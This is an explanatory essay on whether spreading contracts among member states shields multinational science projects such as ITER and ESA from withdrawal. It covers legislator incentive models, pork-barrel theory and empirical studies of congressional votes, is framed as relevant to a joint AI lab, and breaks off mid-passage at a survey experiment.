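# Contracts as protection against withdrawal from multinational science projects, and whether they would protect a joint AI lab

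## Why multinational projects spread their contracts

Multinational science projects are laboratories, machines and space programmes that several states fund and govern together, usually because the cost is too high for any one of them. Examples include the European Space Agency (ESA), the International Space Station and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Much of each member's money often goes back to its own industry, either as orders for parts built at home or as contracts in proportion to what the member pays in.

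One argument for spreading contracts across member states is political. When a project buys from firms in a member state, the firms, workers, regions and legislators who gain from it become a domestic constituency that would act to keep the state in the project. If the argument is right, contracts offer a protection against withdrawal that treaties mostly fail to provide. The argument also matters for a proposed joint AI lab, which several states would fund and govern to build or study advanced AI systems. The lab would spend its money mainly on chips, data centres and staff, and it isn't obvious that this would create the same political support as contracts for magnets and rocket stages.

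### The withdrawal problem

A big project takes decades, but its members decide about money every year or two. ITER's seven members (the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) entered a 35-year membership in October 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. Construction was originally planned to finish in 2016, and full operation is now planned for 2039. The estimated cost of the US share has risen from between $2.1 billion and $3.2 billion to $6.5 billion, in 2023 dollars. The governments that signed the ITER agreement therefore couldn't have known how much their successors would be asked to pay, and they had no power to make them pay it.

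Under US constitutional law, one Congress cannot instruct later Congresses to appropriate money for anything, as Robert Aymar, a former head of ITER, noted in Physics Today's *US falters on commitments to international science projects* (2008). American officials tended to blame their yearly budget process for broken promises. Albrecht Wagner, who then ran a large German physics laboratory, didn't accept the excuse, since Germany and most other states also budget for one or two years at a time. He seems right that short budgets are normal, but states differ in how easily a budget fight about something else can hurt a project.

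Withdrawal can mean formal exit, which the founding agreements make fairly easy. *Article 28 Withdrawal* (1998), reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, lets any partner leave the space station agreement at any time with one year's written notice. ESA's convention is a little stricter. A departing member stays in until the end of the financial year after it gives notice, and it must still pay its share of contract spending already approved, according to JAXA's *Article XXIV*. The United States has formally left ITER once, during the design phase in 1998, over cost and management. It announced its return in January 2003, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003).

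A country can also remain a member of a project without paying. The space station agreement's funding article, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), makes each partner's financial obligations subject to "the availability of appropriated funds" and requires only best efforts to obtain them. A partner whose parliament refuses the money has arguably not breached the agreement. Pledges to ESA can also be provisional. At the agency's 2025 ministerial meeting, Belgium had until the end of January 2026 to confirm parts of its contributions to specific programmes (ESA, 2025).

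The US budget for fiscal year 2008 was a clear case of non-payment to ITER. Appropriators in both chambers had approved the full $160 million. In December 2007, however, congressional leaders had to shrink their spending bills to fit President Bush's caps, and they looked for cuts among the president's own priorities. Physics Today reported that nobody in Congress had objected to ITER itself. The final text, which AIP quoted, provided "$0 for the U.S. contribution to ITER" and $10.7 million for related research, and it barred the Department of Energy from filling the gap with other fusion money. The department insisted that the United States remained committed, but World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter* reported that it deferred its cash payments, postponed some design work and did not start ordering the hardware that takes longest to make.

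US funding for ITER resumed the next year but was unsteady. It was $62 million in fiscal 2017 and $280 million in fiscal 2020, in 2023 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. During the fiscal 2018 budget negotiations, AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER* noted that the country had never come close to making the annual payments it had committed to. Protection against withdrawal therefore has to cover missed payments as well as formal notices, and missed payments are harder to guard against because a country can miss them without deciding to leave.

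### Three ways of spreading the work

ITER's members contribute mostly in kind, supplying components or services instead of cash. *Sharing the ITER pie*, by the ITER Organization, puts these in-kind contributions at 90 percent of the total. Each member has a Domestic Agency that contracts with the member's own industry and delivers the finished parts to France, so most of what each member spends on the reactor goes to its own suppliers.

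ESA spends its members' contributions on contracts with their firms under a rule of geographic return, so each member's firms receive contracts roughly in proportion to its contribution. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* describes how the agency measures this with a return coefficient, which is a country's share of contract value divided by its share of contributions.

NASA, the US space agency, spread its space station contracts across the United States. Handberg (2001), in *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs*, credits this with building the national support that got the station through Congress by a single vote in the early 1990s. NASA spread these contracts within one member country, whereas ITER and ESA spread theirs among members. A rule that guarantees a member state its fair share can leave open where in that state the money is spent, which is what a legislator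 with a district cares about.

### From a contract to a vote

All three arrangements would protect a project through the same chain of events. It has five links, and each can fail.

1. Money reaches a place. The project signs a contract with a local firm, and the firm does the work there and not at a subsidiary abroad. ESA has had to watch for this. Before the euro it calculated returns from the currency of payment, and its officials had to check that the currency matched the country where the work was really going on.

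2. Jobs and revenue follow. A contract may only keep existing staff busy for some months, or the firm may pass most of the value to subcontractors elsewhere.

3. Firms and voters know where the jobs came from. Kasdin and Lin (2019), in *Contracts, Agency Vulnerability, and the Allocation of Federal Funds*, point out that legislators can claim credit only for awards large enough for people to notice. US ITER work had brought industry more than $900 million by the end of 2023, and the awards, including those to universities and national laboratories, reached 46 states. An even split of the industry money among those states would give each less than $20 million over some seventeen years. Few voters would notice that.

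4. They press their legislators. A firm with many customers may save its lobbying for a bigger one. On US defence spending, where the idea has had the most study, Thorpe, in *The American Warfare State*, notes that most quantitative research finds no systematic effect of local defence money on members' support for military budgets. She does find one among members whose districts rely on the industry economically.

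5. Those legislators can stop the withdrawal. For this some of them must be pivotal legislators, whose votes decide whether a measure passes, and there must be a vote for them to decide. John Marburger, Bush's science adviser, said of the 2008 ITER cut that lawmakers never voted on the energy department's budget as a separate bill. In many states, moreover, a government can give notice of exit from an international agreement without asking parliament first.

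The mechanism needs all five links, so it is less reliable than any one of them. If each link held four times out of five, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative, and real links are not independent, since a town will know about and fight for a contract big enough to employ it. This dependence is some reason to expect the mechanism to work well in a few places and hardly at all in most.

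The 2008 case is weaker evidence against the idea that contracts protect a project than it first appears. The ITER agreement had been in force for only two months when Congress removed the money, and the largest American orders did not exist yet, so few firms had anything to lose. A domestic constituency can form only after spending starts, so it gives a project little help in its first years, however the project shares out the work.

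### Why a few firms can outweigh everyone else

The fourth link depends on an old observation in political science about concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. When a policy gives a lot to a small group and takes a little from everybody, only the small group has a reason to organise.

US sugar policy is a standard example. The federal government limits supply, which keeps the domestic price high. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Sugar Program* (2023) put the resulting loss to the economy at around $1 billion a year. Food Business News' *GAO report cites deficiencies in US sugar policy* gives the underlying estimates, in which growers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion and consumers pay $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. Spread over roughly 340 million people, the consumers' loss is about $7 to $10 each per year. Few people would write to a member of Congress over that amount,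 but a grower whose farm depends on the price will write, donate and attend hearings.

Evans, in *Pork Barrel Politics* (2011), a survey of research on Congress, describes local benefits as divisible goods that go to particular states or districts while all taxpayers share the cost. Project contracts fit this description. She writes that one reason legislators respond to such benefits is that they can believably claim credit for a bridge or a contract at home, but hardly ever for a broad national policy. One line of work in her survey holds that agencies place spending where it will win their programmes support in Congress.

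The comparison with sugar fails in one respect, because the people who pay for a science project are not all scattered taxpayers. ITER took about 30 percent of the US government's fusion research budget in fiscal 2024, and the Congressional Research Service reports recurring worry in Congress and among scientists that this leaves too little for domestic fusion research. Those scientists are few, well informed and directly affected, so they form a concentrated group on the other side. When a budget is fixed, every project has rivals of this sort. In Handberg's account of the fights of the early 1990s, a central factor was a cap on discretionary spending, which left Congress unable to fund everything.

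### Winning approval and preventing exit

Contracts may help a multinational project win approval at the start, and they may also stop a member from leaving later. People who say that contracts "buy support" usually don't distinguish between these purposes. Critics of US weapons buying do separate the two stages. Spinney (1990), in *Defense Power Games*, attacked what he saw as gaming and vote-trading between the Pentagon and Congress. A web guide to his essay, also headed *Defense Power Games*, defines two tactics. "Front loading" is understating a weapon's full cost so that the programme gets started. "Political engineering" is placing contracts in many congressional districts so that Congress finds it hard to cut back or cancel the programme once it has started.

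The distinction matters for evidence, because success at the first stage tells us little about the second. Approval runs on promises. Before anyone has signed a contract, every qualified firm can hope for one, and so can its legislator. After the awards only the winners still have a stake, so the coalition that started a project may be wider than the one left to defend it. The Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, got through the 1980s with talk of jobs and competitiveness much like the station's. By the early 1990s, on Handberg's account, Congress saw it as a Texas project with little in it for the rest of the country, and cancelled it. (The two projects differed in a good deal besides their contracts, so the pair can't settle how much the contracts did.)

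ESA's geographic return rule is an example of using contracts to attract contributions. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* calls the rule a significant incentive for members to contribute generously. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish whether a country's space firms would make it harder for their government to cut its pledge.

Another, simpler explanation for rules of this kind is that states want something for their money. ESA's convention lists the aims of its industrial policy: cost-effectiveness, European firms that can compete on world markets, fair participation for all members, and open bidding where it doesn't conflict with the other aims. The list doesn't include keeping members in. The 2005 US law that authorised talks on joining ITER set terms that read like a careful buyer's. It required a share of high-technology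 components at least proportionate to the American contribution and, in the same passage, full access to data and no liability for other members' cost overruns.

A return rule can create a lobby even if nobody intended it to, because a firm that depends on station or reactor contracts will defend them. The rule itself is therefore not proof of intent. Evidence for the protective effect has to come from what legislators and governments did when they had a chance to leave or stop paying.

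## How widely and how thickly to spread contracts

A legislator who decides whether a country should stay in a project is choosing between two futures. In one, local firms finish their work and taxpayers go on paying for it. In the other, taxpayers keep the money, and the government may spend some of it in the same district in another way. A small model makes the comparison explicit. The legislator supports staying if

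sR − A − tC + V > 0

where

- R is the project money that the country has still to spend with its own firms, and s is the share of it that will go to the legislator's district;
- A is the replacement spending, meaning national money for the same firms or region, that the district could expect after an exit;
- C is what the rest of the membership will cost the national treasury, and t is the share of that cost that falls on the district's taxpayers;
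- V is the value, in money, that the legislator puts on all other reasons, such as the science, an alliance or party loyalty. It can be negative.

Fleck and Kilby took a similar approach to congressional votes on foreign aid.

The model does not include money the project has already spent in the district, because the district has that money whether the country stays or leaves. A firm that earned $500 million from a project over the past decade and expects no further orders has no financial reason to defend it. Past spending can still matter indirectly. If it paid for a factory that makes only one kind of part, later orders are more likely to come to the district (a higher s) and other work is harder to find (a lower A).

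The model counts the full value of a contract as a gain. An economist would object to this because most of a contract pays for labour and materials that the district could have put to other uses, so the real gain is much smaller. Legislators don't seem to make that correction. Evans (2004), in *Greasing the Wheels*, a book on how congressional leaders use local projects to pass laws, notes that politicians can present a project's cost as a benefit when the money is spent in the district.

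### Why districts want projects to be too big

This way of counting goes back to *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981). In the simplest version of its argument, a country's n districts share taxes equally, so each dollar added to a local project costs the district only 1/n of a dollar. A planner for the whole country would stop enlarging the project when the last dollar brought a dollar of benefit, but the district's representative would continue until it brought only 1/n of a dollar. In the US House of Representatives, which has 435 districts, that is about a quarter of a cent. The project grows further if the representative also counts the local spending as a benefit.

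Economists call this the law of 1/n, because it predicts more waste as the number of districts rises. *Districting and Government Overspending* (Baqir, 2002) found that governments with more districts spent considerably more, except where the executive held concentrated power. It is uncertain whether having more districts causes the higher spending, because places that like large government may also choose to have more elected officials (*Spatially Targeted Government Spending and Heterogeneous Constituent Cost Shares*, 2009).

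For a joint project, the law means that contracts weaken legislators' opposition to rising costs as well as to staying in. A district with a contract pays such a small share of the bill that an overrun hardly changes what it pays, and part of the overrun may go to the local firm.

The bias should be weaker between member states than between districts, because a state that receives contracts in proportion to its payments bears the full cost of its own share. Wallis and Weingast, writing about public works in the United States, call this principle benefit taxation. If each region pays in proportion to what it gains, no region outside the project loses. But a strict return rule also leaves no winners. When a state gets back exactly what it pays, its contracts and payments cancel out, and only its other reasons for staying can be weighed against any replacement spending.

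### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has $9 billion left to spend on a project, all of which will go to its own firms, and that nobody has yet offered replacement spending. The country has 435 districts that pay equal taxes, so each district's share of the cost is about $21 million, wherever the contracts go.

If the project spreads the contracts evenly over all 435 districts, each district also receives about $21 million, which cancels out its share of the cost. Legislators then have no financial reason to defend or oppose the project, even though it has firms in every part of the country. If the country also had to send $1 billion abroad, every district would be about $2 million better off outside the project.

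If the contracts go to only 60 districts, each receives $150 million, a net gain of about $129 million. The other 375 districts lose $21 million each, so if legislators voted on money alone, the project would lose by 375 to 60. But $21 million is only about $26 per resident over the rest of the project's life, and hardly anyone would notice it. It is more realistic to assume that the 375 legislators ignore the money and vote for other reasons, while the 60 always vote to stay. A majority is 218, so the project needs 158 of the 375, or 42 percent, whereas without contracts it would need half of the House. If opinion was evenly split, the contracts add only about 30 votes, because half of the 60 legislators would have voted to stay anyway. Large contracts in a few districts can therefore save a project that already has wide support, but not an unpopular one.

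The project could also spread its contracts across an intermediate number of districts. If legislators would fight for any contract of $50 million or more, the same money would cover 180 districts, and the project would need only 38 votes from the other 255. But each of those contracts would start at the $50 million minimum, so its remaining value would fall below that as firms did the work and were paid.

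| Left to spend | Each of 435 districts | Each of 180 districts | Each of 60 districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $21 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| $6 billion | $14 million | $33 million | $100 million |
| $3 billion | $7 million | $17 million | $50 million |

With a threshold of $50 million, all 180 districts would stop supporting the project soon after the first payments, while the 60 would keep supporting it until two-thirds of the money had been paid out. Support from contracts should therefore peak soon after the main awards and then decline, unless the project keeps placing new contracts.

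An offer of replacement spending makes the decline more dangerous. If the government offered one of the 60 districts $40 million to accept an exit, the district would still be $89 million better off with the project while $9 billion remained, but that advantage would disappear when about $2.8 billion was left. This assumes a constant offer, though a government that leaves late saves less and may offer less. The other reasons for staying may also grow stronger towards the end, when a small further payment will bring a working machine.

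### How many legislators to win over

Political scientists have long disagreed about how many districts a spending bill will reward. According to Evans, some theorists expect a bare majority, because each member gets more of a fixed sum when fewer share it. Others expect a universal coalition, in which every legislator who wants a project gets one.

The case for universal coalitions, which give every district a project, rests on legislators' uncertainty about whether they would be in the majority. Suppose each project is worth $10 million to its district and costs $8 million, which all districts share. If every district gets a project, each gains $2 million. If only a bare majority get projects, each district's tax bill is about $4 million, so districts in the majority gain about $6 million and the others lose about $4 million. A legislator with an even chance of being on either side can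 expect to gain about $1 million, compared with a certain $2 million from the universal coalition.

Congress's actual spending fits neither theory well. In her later survey, Evans cites a study of federal assistance in the 1980s which found that the benefits of particular programmes did not reach even a bare majority of districts. Another study, of earmarks (sums that Congress directs to named local projects), found that Army water projects reached more than 90 percent of districts but most other kinds reached a minority. Part of the reason is that most districts aren't eligible for most kinds of spending. This matters a great deal for a fusion reactor or a rocket, because few towns have a firm that can build the main parts. To have a supplier in every district, a project would have to place small orders for ordinary goods in the rest, and those contracts are the least likely to influence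 a legislator.

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) gives another reason to go beyond a bare majority. In its model, a rival moves second and can try to break the first buyer's coalition. In an invented example, nine legislators have no preference of their own, five votes win, and the rival will spend up to $12 million. If the first buyer pays five legislators, the rival has to win over only one, so each of the five must receive $12 million to be safe. If the first buyer pays six, the rival has to win over two, so $6 million each is enough.

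| Legislators paid | Votes the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $12 million | $60 million |
| 6 | 2 | $6 million | $36 million |
| 7 | 3 | $4 million | $28 million |
| 9 | 5 | $2.4 million | $21.6 million |

Paying everyone costs little more than a third of what paying a bare majority costs. The cheapest number of legislators to pay falls if they dislike the measure and want compensation for supporting it, and would be eight if each needed another $3 million. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) works out when it is cheapest to pay a bare majority or the whole legislature, and corrects a condition that Groseclose and Snyder had given.

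The order of moves in this model resembles a withdrawal. A project places its contracts years ahead, and a government that wants to leave can then study where they went and offer replacement spending wherever it will cost least. That is probably the best argument for spreading contracts widely. It doesn't justify spreading them evenly over 435 districts, because each district's net gain would then be zero and the government could win over any of them for almost nothing.

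Evans studies how leaders use local benefits to win the last votes they need for general-interest laws, which affect the whole country. In 1985 Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the tax-writing committee of the House, needed his committee's approval for a major tax reform. He added special tax breaks for stadiums, parking garages and a convention centre in the districts of members he wanted to win over. Members who planned to vote against the bill got nothing. A leader in this position doesn't have to give benefits to a majority, because some members already support the bill on its merits.

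The method tends to become more expensive with use. In 1987 House leaders gave highway projects to 76 members, about 17 percent of the House. Other members could then see that uncommitted votes were valuable, so they had a reason to hide their support until they were offered a project. Evans reports that the next highway bill had projects for 60 percent of members, and that the 1998 bill had them for 86 percent of districts.

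Rostenkowski could refuse a tax break to a member who intended to vote no, but an international project can hardly move a half-built component out of a district because its legislator voted to leave. If the project survives, the district keeps its work no matter how its legislator voted. A legislator who expects others to save the project can therefore trade the vote for something else, so contracts secure votes less reliably than the model implies.

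### When spreading pays for itself

Spreading work usually costs money, because more factories have to tool up, engineers have to fit together parts from more suppliers, and the project can't always choose the cheapest bidder. The protection is worth the money only if it cuts the probability of exit by at least K/L, where K is the added cost and L is the loss an exit would cause.

If spreading the contracts added $2 billion in costs and an exit would destroy $8 billion in value (both figures are invented), spreading would break even if it cut the risk of an exit by 2/8, or 25 percentage points, for example from 40 percent to 15 percent. If the risk was only 20 percent to begin with, spreading could not pay for itself even by removing the risk entirely.

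The cut in the risk of exit has to be a net figure, because spreading contracts also makes the project more expensive, and a higher cost gives members a stronger reason to leave. Cost was a reason the United States left ITER in 1998. Some of the added cost may not belong in the test, however. If states would refuse to join without work for their own firms, the project has to spread its contracts anyway, and any protection against exit comes at no extra cost.

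### Hard to start and hard to stop

The break-even test assumes that the project's value is known, but when the technology is new, nobody knows it at the start. The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll concluded in *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983) that, before they begin, programmes to commercialise a technology are relatively unattractive as a source of local benefits. The support model suggests that this is because, while the work is still in the laboratory, the remaining money is small or uncertain and no legislator can tell which districts will get it.

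They argued that once a programme is under way, politicians gain a reason to rush the research and move on to a demonstration plant, where the large contracts are. Politicians also have reason to continue after they know that the expected payoff doesn't justify the cost, and to redefine the goals so that commercial use matters less. Noll (2003), in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, said programmes are hard to cancel because of the political weight of the jobs and investments that would be lost.

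Cohen and Noll tested the theory on the space shuttle and on the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a demonstration nuclear plant planned for Tennessee. The government had wanted breeder reactors, which produce their own fuel, because it expected fast growth in electricity use, scarce uranium and a booming market for ordinary reactors. Cohen told Michaud (1991), in *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that none of these expectations still held by 1975. Work on Clinch River continued for another eight years, with subcontracts all over the country. As the cost estimates grew, the government cut back breeder research to pay for the plant. If contracts protected the programme, they protected its construction at the expense of the science. Cohen thought managers learn to make a project "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right" as a way of seeking stability.

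Some federal programmes have ended too early. Noll describes two from the 1970s, on broadcast satellites and solar cells, that backed several competing approaches and did well at first. The government cancelled both when the new technologies began to hurt some firms. In *Privatizing Public Research*, Cohen and Noll (1995) expected political support for federal research to be fragile, because failures weaken it and successes turn the losing firms against it. A domestic constituency can therefore keep a poor programme going or help to end a good one, depending on which firms stand to lose.

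The evidence for all this comes from a small set of American cases. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) covered six programmes, and Cohen counted four as failures because the government didn't change course when the evidence turned bad. Case histories can show that a doubtful project survived while firms across the country were working on it, but not easily how much the subcontracts contributed, since an agency's pride or one powerful senator could also have kept it going.

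### Protection against a justified exit

Clinch River also illustrates the main objection to using contracts this way. Contracts that stop a country from leaving on impulse will also stop it from leaving for good reasons, because its firms lose the same orders in both cases. To include this in the break-even test, suppose that one exit in four would be justified and save $4 billion, while each of the others would destroy $8 billion. The average exit would then destroy $5 billion (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4), and spreading contracts would have to cut the probability of exit by 40 percentage points, instead of 25, to break even.

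A defender of spreading contracts can answer that one member leaving is different from all the members cancelling the project. A state that leaves a half-built machine considers what it will save, but has little reason to consider what the others have spent on parts that now have nothing to connect to. States will therefore leave more often than is good for the group, and a barrier to unilateral withdrawal corrects for this. The members can still close the project together if it turns out to be a mistake.

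This answer is sound in principle, but the firms that oppose one member's exit will also oppose a joint closure, and they will lobby every member government at once. Clinch River needed a decision from only one government, and that took eight years. Cohen proposed budgeting for science separately from technology development, which would protect research from a project's overruns but wouldn't make the project easier to stop. The members of a joint project could also agree at the start on dates when it will end unless they vote to renew it, and set aside money to compensate contractors after a joint closure. The agreement would have to limit that money to joint closures, because if a state could draw on it when leaving alone, the money would serve as replacement spending and make withdrawal easier.

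## Whether contracts change votes

The calculations above all assume that a contract in a district can change how its legislator votes. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where Congress records many of its members' votes and agencies publish where their contracts go. Researchers have used these records to study votes on space, foreign aid and defence. These were votes on national programmes, so the studies give only indirect evidence of whether contracts would keep a country in an international project.

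### Votes on NASA's budget

Machay and Steinberg (2020), in *NASA Funding in Congress*, analysed five House votes on space bills. They estimated how a member's chance of voting yes varied with NASA's procurement spending per head in their state the year before. They controlled for the member's party, age, gender and technical education, the state's income and unemployment, and the presence of a NASA centre. Three of the bills authorised NASA's budget. The other two regulated private space companies and had little or no effect on NASA's funding.

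| Bill | House vote | Effect of one more dollar of procurement per head | Effect of being a Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA authorisation, 1992 | 361–36 | +0.1 points (not significant) | −7 points |
| NASA authorisation, 2000 | 259–168 | +0.3 points | −69 points |
| Commercial launch, 2004 | 269–120 | 0 | −62 points |
| NASA authorisation, 2010 | 304–118 | +0.3 points | +9 points |
| Commercial launch, 2015 | 284–133 | 0 | −75 points |

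NASA procurement averaged $33 per head before the 2000 vote and $37 before the 2010 vote. A member from an average state was therefore roughly 10 points more likely to vote yes than a similar member from a state with no NASA contracts. The gap between the parties was much larger in 2000, at 69 points, but about the same size in 2010, at 9 points. Contracts may matter most when the parties haven't taken sides, though two votes are weak evidence. Party can also change members' minds about a programme they already know. Machay and Steinberg cite earlier work finding that a dozen Republicans supported the space station under President George H. W. Bush and opposed it under President Clinton, while thirteen Democrats moved the other way.

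If the estimates measure cause and effect, these percentages mean that average procurement brought in roughly 43 votes in 2000 and 47 in 2010. Without those votes, the 2000 bill would still have narrowly reached the simple majority of 214 it needed, but the 2010 bill would have fallen short of the two-thirds of the House, or 282 votes, that it needed.

By the same calculation, ITER's contracts would change almost no votes. Its contracts with American industry have come to about 16 cents per head a year, while NASA was spending about two hundred times as much. At 0.3 percentage points per dollar, ITER's contracts would add about 0.05 points, or a fifth of one vote in the House.

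The procurement figures cover whole states, which makes the estimates hard to interpret. A member whose district builds rocket engines has the same figure as one from the same state whose district has no NASA supplier. The average effect could therefore come from a large effect on a few members and none on the rest, which has very different implications in the support model from a small effect on everyone. The 425 votes in the 2000 analysis also share only about 50 procurement figures. Machay and Steinberg mention no correction for this, and without one the estimates will look more precise than they are.

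Their 2010 model also fits badly. It predicts 72.5 percent of votes correctly, while guessing that every member would vote yes gets 72.0 percent right, a difference of two votes out of 422. It scores 0.027 on Youden's J, where a useless model gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The model leaves out most of what divided the House that year, but procurement could still have slightly raised every member's probability of voting yes, since a small shift changes few predictions.

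The results on the two commercial bills support the idea that money was the reason. If high procurement were just a sign that a state likes space, it should have gone with support for private launch companies too, and it didn't. (The comparison isn't perfect, because established NASA contractors may not want to help new rivals.)

A second set of models by Machay and Steinberg fits the theory less well. These models replace procurement with the space industry's share of jobs in the state's transport equipment manufacturing. A higher share was associated with more support in 2010, but in 2000 each extra percentage point was associated with 1.6 points less support. They think party politics around the 2000 bill is the most likely reason. Still, if contracts change votes by creating jobs, a measure of jobs should predict votes at least as well as a measure of money.

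All five bills were contested, which isn't typical. Another five recorded House votes on space bills were nearly unanimous, and the Senate passed its versions without recording votes. An authorisation also only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law. ITER lost its 2008 money in an appropriations law, without any vote on ITER itself, so the loss would not show up in a study of recorded votes on space or fusion bills.

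### Foreign aid contracts

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the government closed in 2025, tracked its contracts by congressional district as early as the 1970s. It later advertised that aid brought direct economic benefits to almost every state. Fleck and Kilby (2001), in *Foreign Aid and Domestic Politics*, asked whether USAID also placed contracts to win votes in Congress.

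In the model, the agency can give work to less qualified contractors because of where they are. This may win a larger aid budget, but each dollar then achieves less. In an invented example, the best contractors produce a dollar's worth of results per dollar and the politically useful ones produce 70 cents. If a fifth of the money goes to the politically useful ones, the average falls to 94 cents. The budget then has to grow by more than 6 percent for the programme to achieve more than it would have with only the best contractors.

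Fleck and Kilby had data on more than 1,000 contractors and 3,000 contracts, and on House votes in the Congress elected in 1994, whose new Republican majority was debating whether to dismantle the aid agencies. The raw figures suggest that contracts won votes for aid. Democrats were five times as likely as Republicans to vote for aid, and their districts received twice as much USAID money. Among Republicans, members of the subcommittee that funds foreign aid were three times as likely as the others to vote for it, and their districts received three times as much USAID money.

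Most of this pattern disappeared when Fleck and Kilby accounted for where the qualified contractors were and for each member's party, general ideology and constituents. USAID did not give noticeably more to swing voters than to firm supporters or opponents, and contract spending did not substantially influence votes. Fleck and Kilby concluded that choosing weaker contractors for political reasons would probably not have raised the aid budget, so the agency was right not to do it.

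Republicans from the Washington area were an exception. Their districts received a great deal of USAID money, and they voted for aid much more often than typical Republicans. This is consistent with legislators responding only to contracts above some threshold, although people near Washington may favour federal agencies for other reasons.

Doeun Kim's 2024 study of the five Congresses from 2009 onwards had a more favourable result. Members whose districts received more aid awards sponsored or cosponsored pro-aid bills more often. Kim argues that American contractors build this support by telling legislators how much of the aid budget comes back to their districts. Such lobbying would be evidence for the fourth link in the chain, that firms press their legislators.

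Kim's result is compatible with Fleck and Kilby's. Cosponsoring a bill is an easy way for a legislator to please a local firm, and the legislator can still follow the party when a vote has consequences. Contractors may also prefer to lobby members who already favour aid, which would produce the same association.

### Defence budgets

Defence contracts are far larger, and researchers have argued for decades about whether they affect votes. Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, distinguished between defending a local contract and supporting military spending in general. Robert Leggett, a California Democrat, was among the members of the Armed Services Committee most eager to cut the defence budget, but he said he would not end work on a submarine if it employed 8,000 people in his district. Ray asked whether such jobs would also lead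 a member to support the Pentagon's other programmes. Earlier studies had found only small correlations between local defence spending and general support for the military in Senate votes, and little sign of any in the House.

A decision to leave a joint project is more like the decision on Leggett's submarine than a vote on the whole defence budget, because it ends one identifiable set of contracts. Studies of budget votes may therefore understate how hard a legislator will fight for a particular project. But very few legislators have close to 8,000 jobs at stake in a science project.

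*Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (Bartels, 1991) did find that Pentagon spending in a member's state affected support for the defence budget as a whole. Bartels studied the first defence budget of the Reagan presidency and used three House votes to estimate the total each of 108 representatives would have preferred. An extra $1,000 of Pentagon spending per head in a member's state was associated with a preferred budget $7.7 billion higher. The standard error was $3.7 billion, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from about $0.5 billion to $15 billion.

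A difference of $1,000 per head is also enormous, since the whole budget of about $200 billion came to less than $900 per American. If one state received $300 more per head than another, the estimate implies that their members' preferred budgets would differ by $2.3 billion, or a little over 1 percent.

Being a Republican added $3.9 billion. Public opinion mattered more than either. A typical difference in opinion between two districts, slightly under half a point on a seven-point scale, was associated with a difference of about $6 billion. Bartels notes that local spending also affects opinion, so his figure for opinion may include some of the influence of contracts. Members from states with higher federal taxes seemed to want smaller budgets, but he couldn't distinguish that effect from zero. This is consistent with legislators paying more attention to what a programme spends in their state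 than to what it costs taxpayers there, though both estimates are rough. Like the NASA figures, his spending data cover whole states.

*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* disputes the usual conclusion that ideology decides votes on security and local economic interests hardly matter. One of its objections is that earlier studies looked only at the benefits of supplying the military and ignored what constituents stand to gain or lose from the wider aims of security policy. This is a good argument that economic interests matter, but a weaker one that contracts do, because an exporter may care a great deal about security abroad without selling the Pentagon anything.

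*The American Warfare State* gives another reason why studies may have found so little effect on votes. Most of them assumed that defence money matters equally wherever it goes, but a town with few other employers depends on it far more than a city with a mixed economy. Averaging across all districts would largely hide how legislators from such towns respond to the money.

### Whether the contract or the support came first

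A correlation between contracts and votes can also arise because contracts go to districts whose legislators already support the programme or have power over it. Kasdin and Lin compared how contract sizes changed in Democratic and Republican districts after the 2006 elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress. They found that agencies responded to the election by giving larger contracts to Democratic districts. Someone comparing districts a year or two later might have concluded that the contracts had won over the Democratic members.

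This problem is probably smaller in defence. Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2001), in *The Great Arsenal of Democracy*, summarised five studies of whether powerful members of Congress attract military contracts, including Mayer (1991). Few found that committee seats or seniority mattered much.

The risk of reverse causation also depends on what the government is buying. In the Second World War, according to earlier research that Rhode and colleagues cite, military purchases went mainly to states that already had the industrial capacity. Party loyalty helped to explain where the government built new plants. Donald Nelson, who was in charge of siting defence plants in 1941, recalled that "platoons of Senators and Representatives" came to see his office. An agency can put a new plant in many places, but it has to buy a specialised part from a firm that can make it. Reverse causation should therefore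 be less of a worry for reactor magnets than for a new building.

A third factor may also explain both the contracts and the votes. A region with an old aerospace industry will win space contracts on merit, and its voters may elect people who support space programs. Statistical controls for party and income only partly address this problem.

*Reversal of Fortune* (Basuchoudhary, Pecorino and Shughart, 1999), a study of the Superconducting Super Collider, avoids much of the difficulty by following the same legislators before and after the site was chosen. Several states competed to host the accelerator, and their representatives all had a reason to support it until the government chose Texas. The study found that representatives from the losing states were significantly more likely than others to switch from voting for the project to voting against it. The most likely explanation is that they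 had supported it because they hoped their states would get the work. Rising costs probably don't explain the difference, because members from every other state knew about them too.

This is fairly strong evidence that local money can change votes, but the support won by the competition for the site lasted only until the decision.

### What voters give credit for

Voters will defend a project only if they care that its money is spent locally. Heinrich and Peterson (2020), in *Foreign Policy as Pork-barrel Spending*, tested whether they do in a survey experiment with American citizens. Each person read about a change in foreign aid that would raise or cut spending in a city. The city was randomly assigned to be either the nearest large one in the person's state or one elsewhere in the country. Some versions also described a senator who had worked to get the money or had tried and failed to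 prevent the cut.

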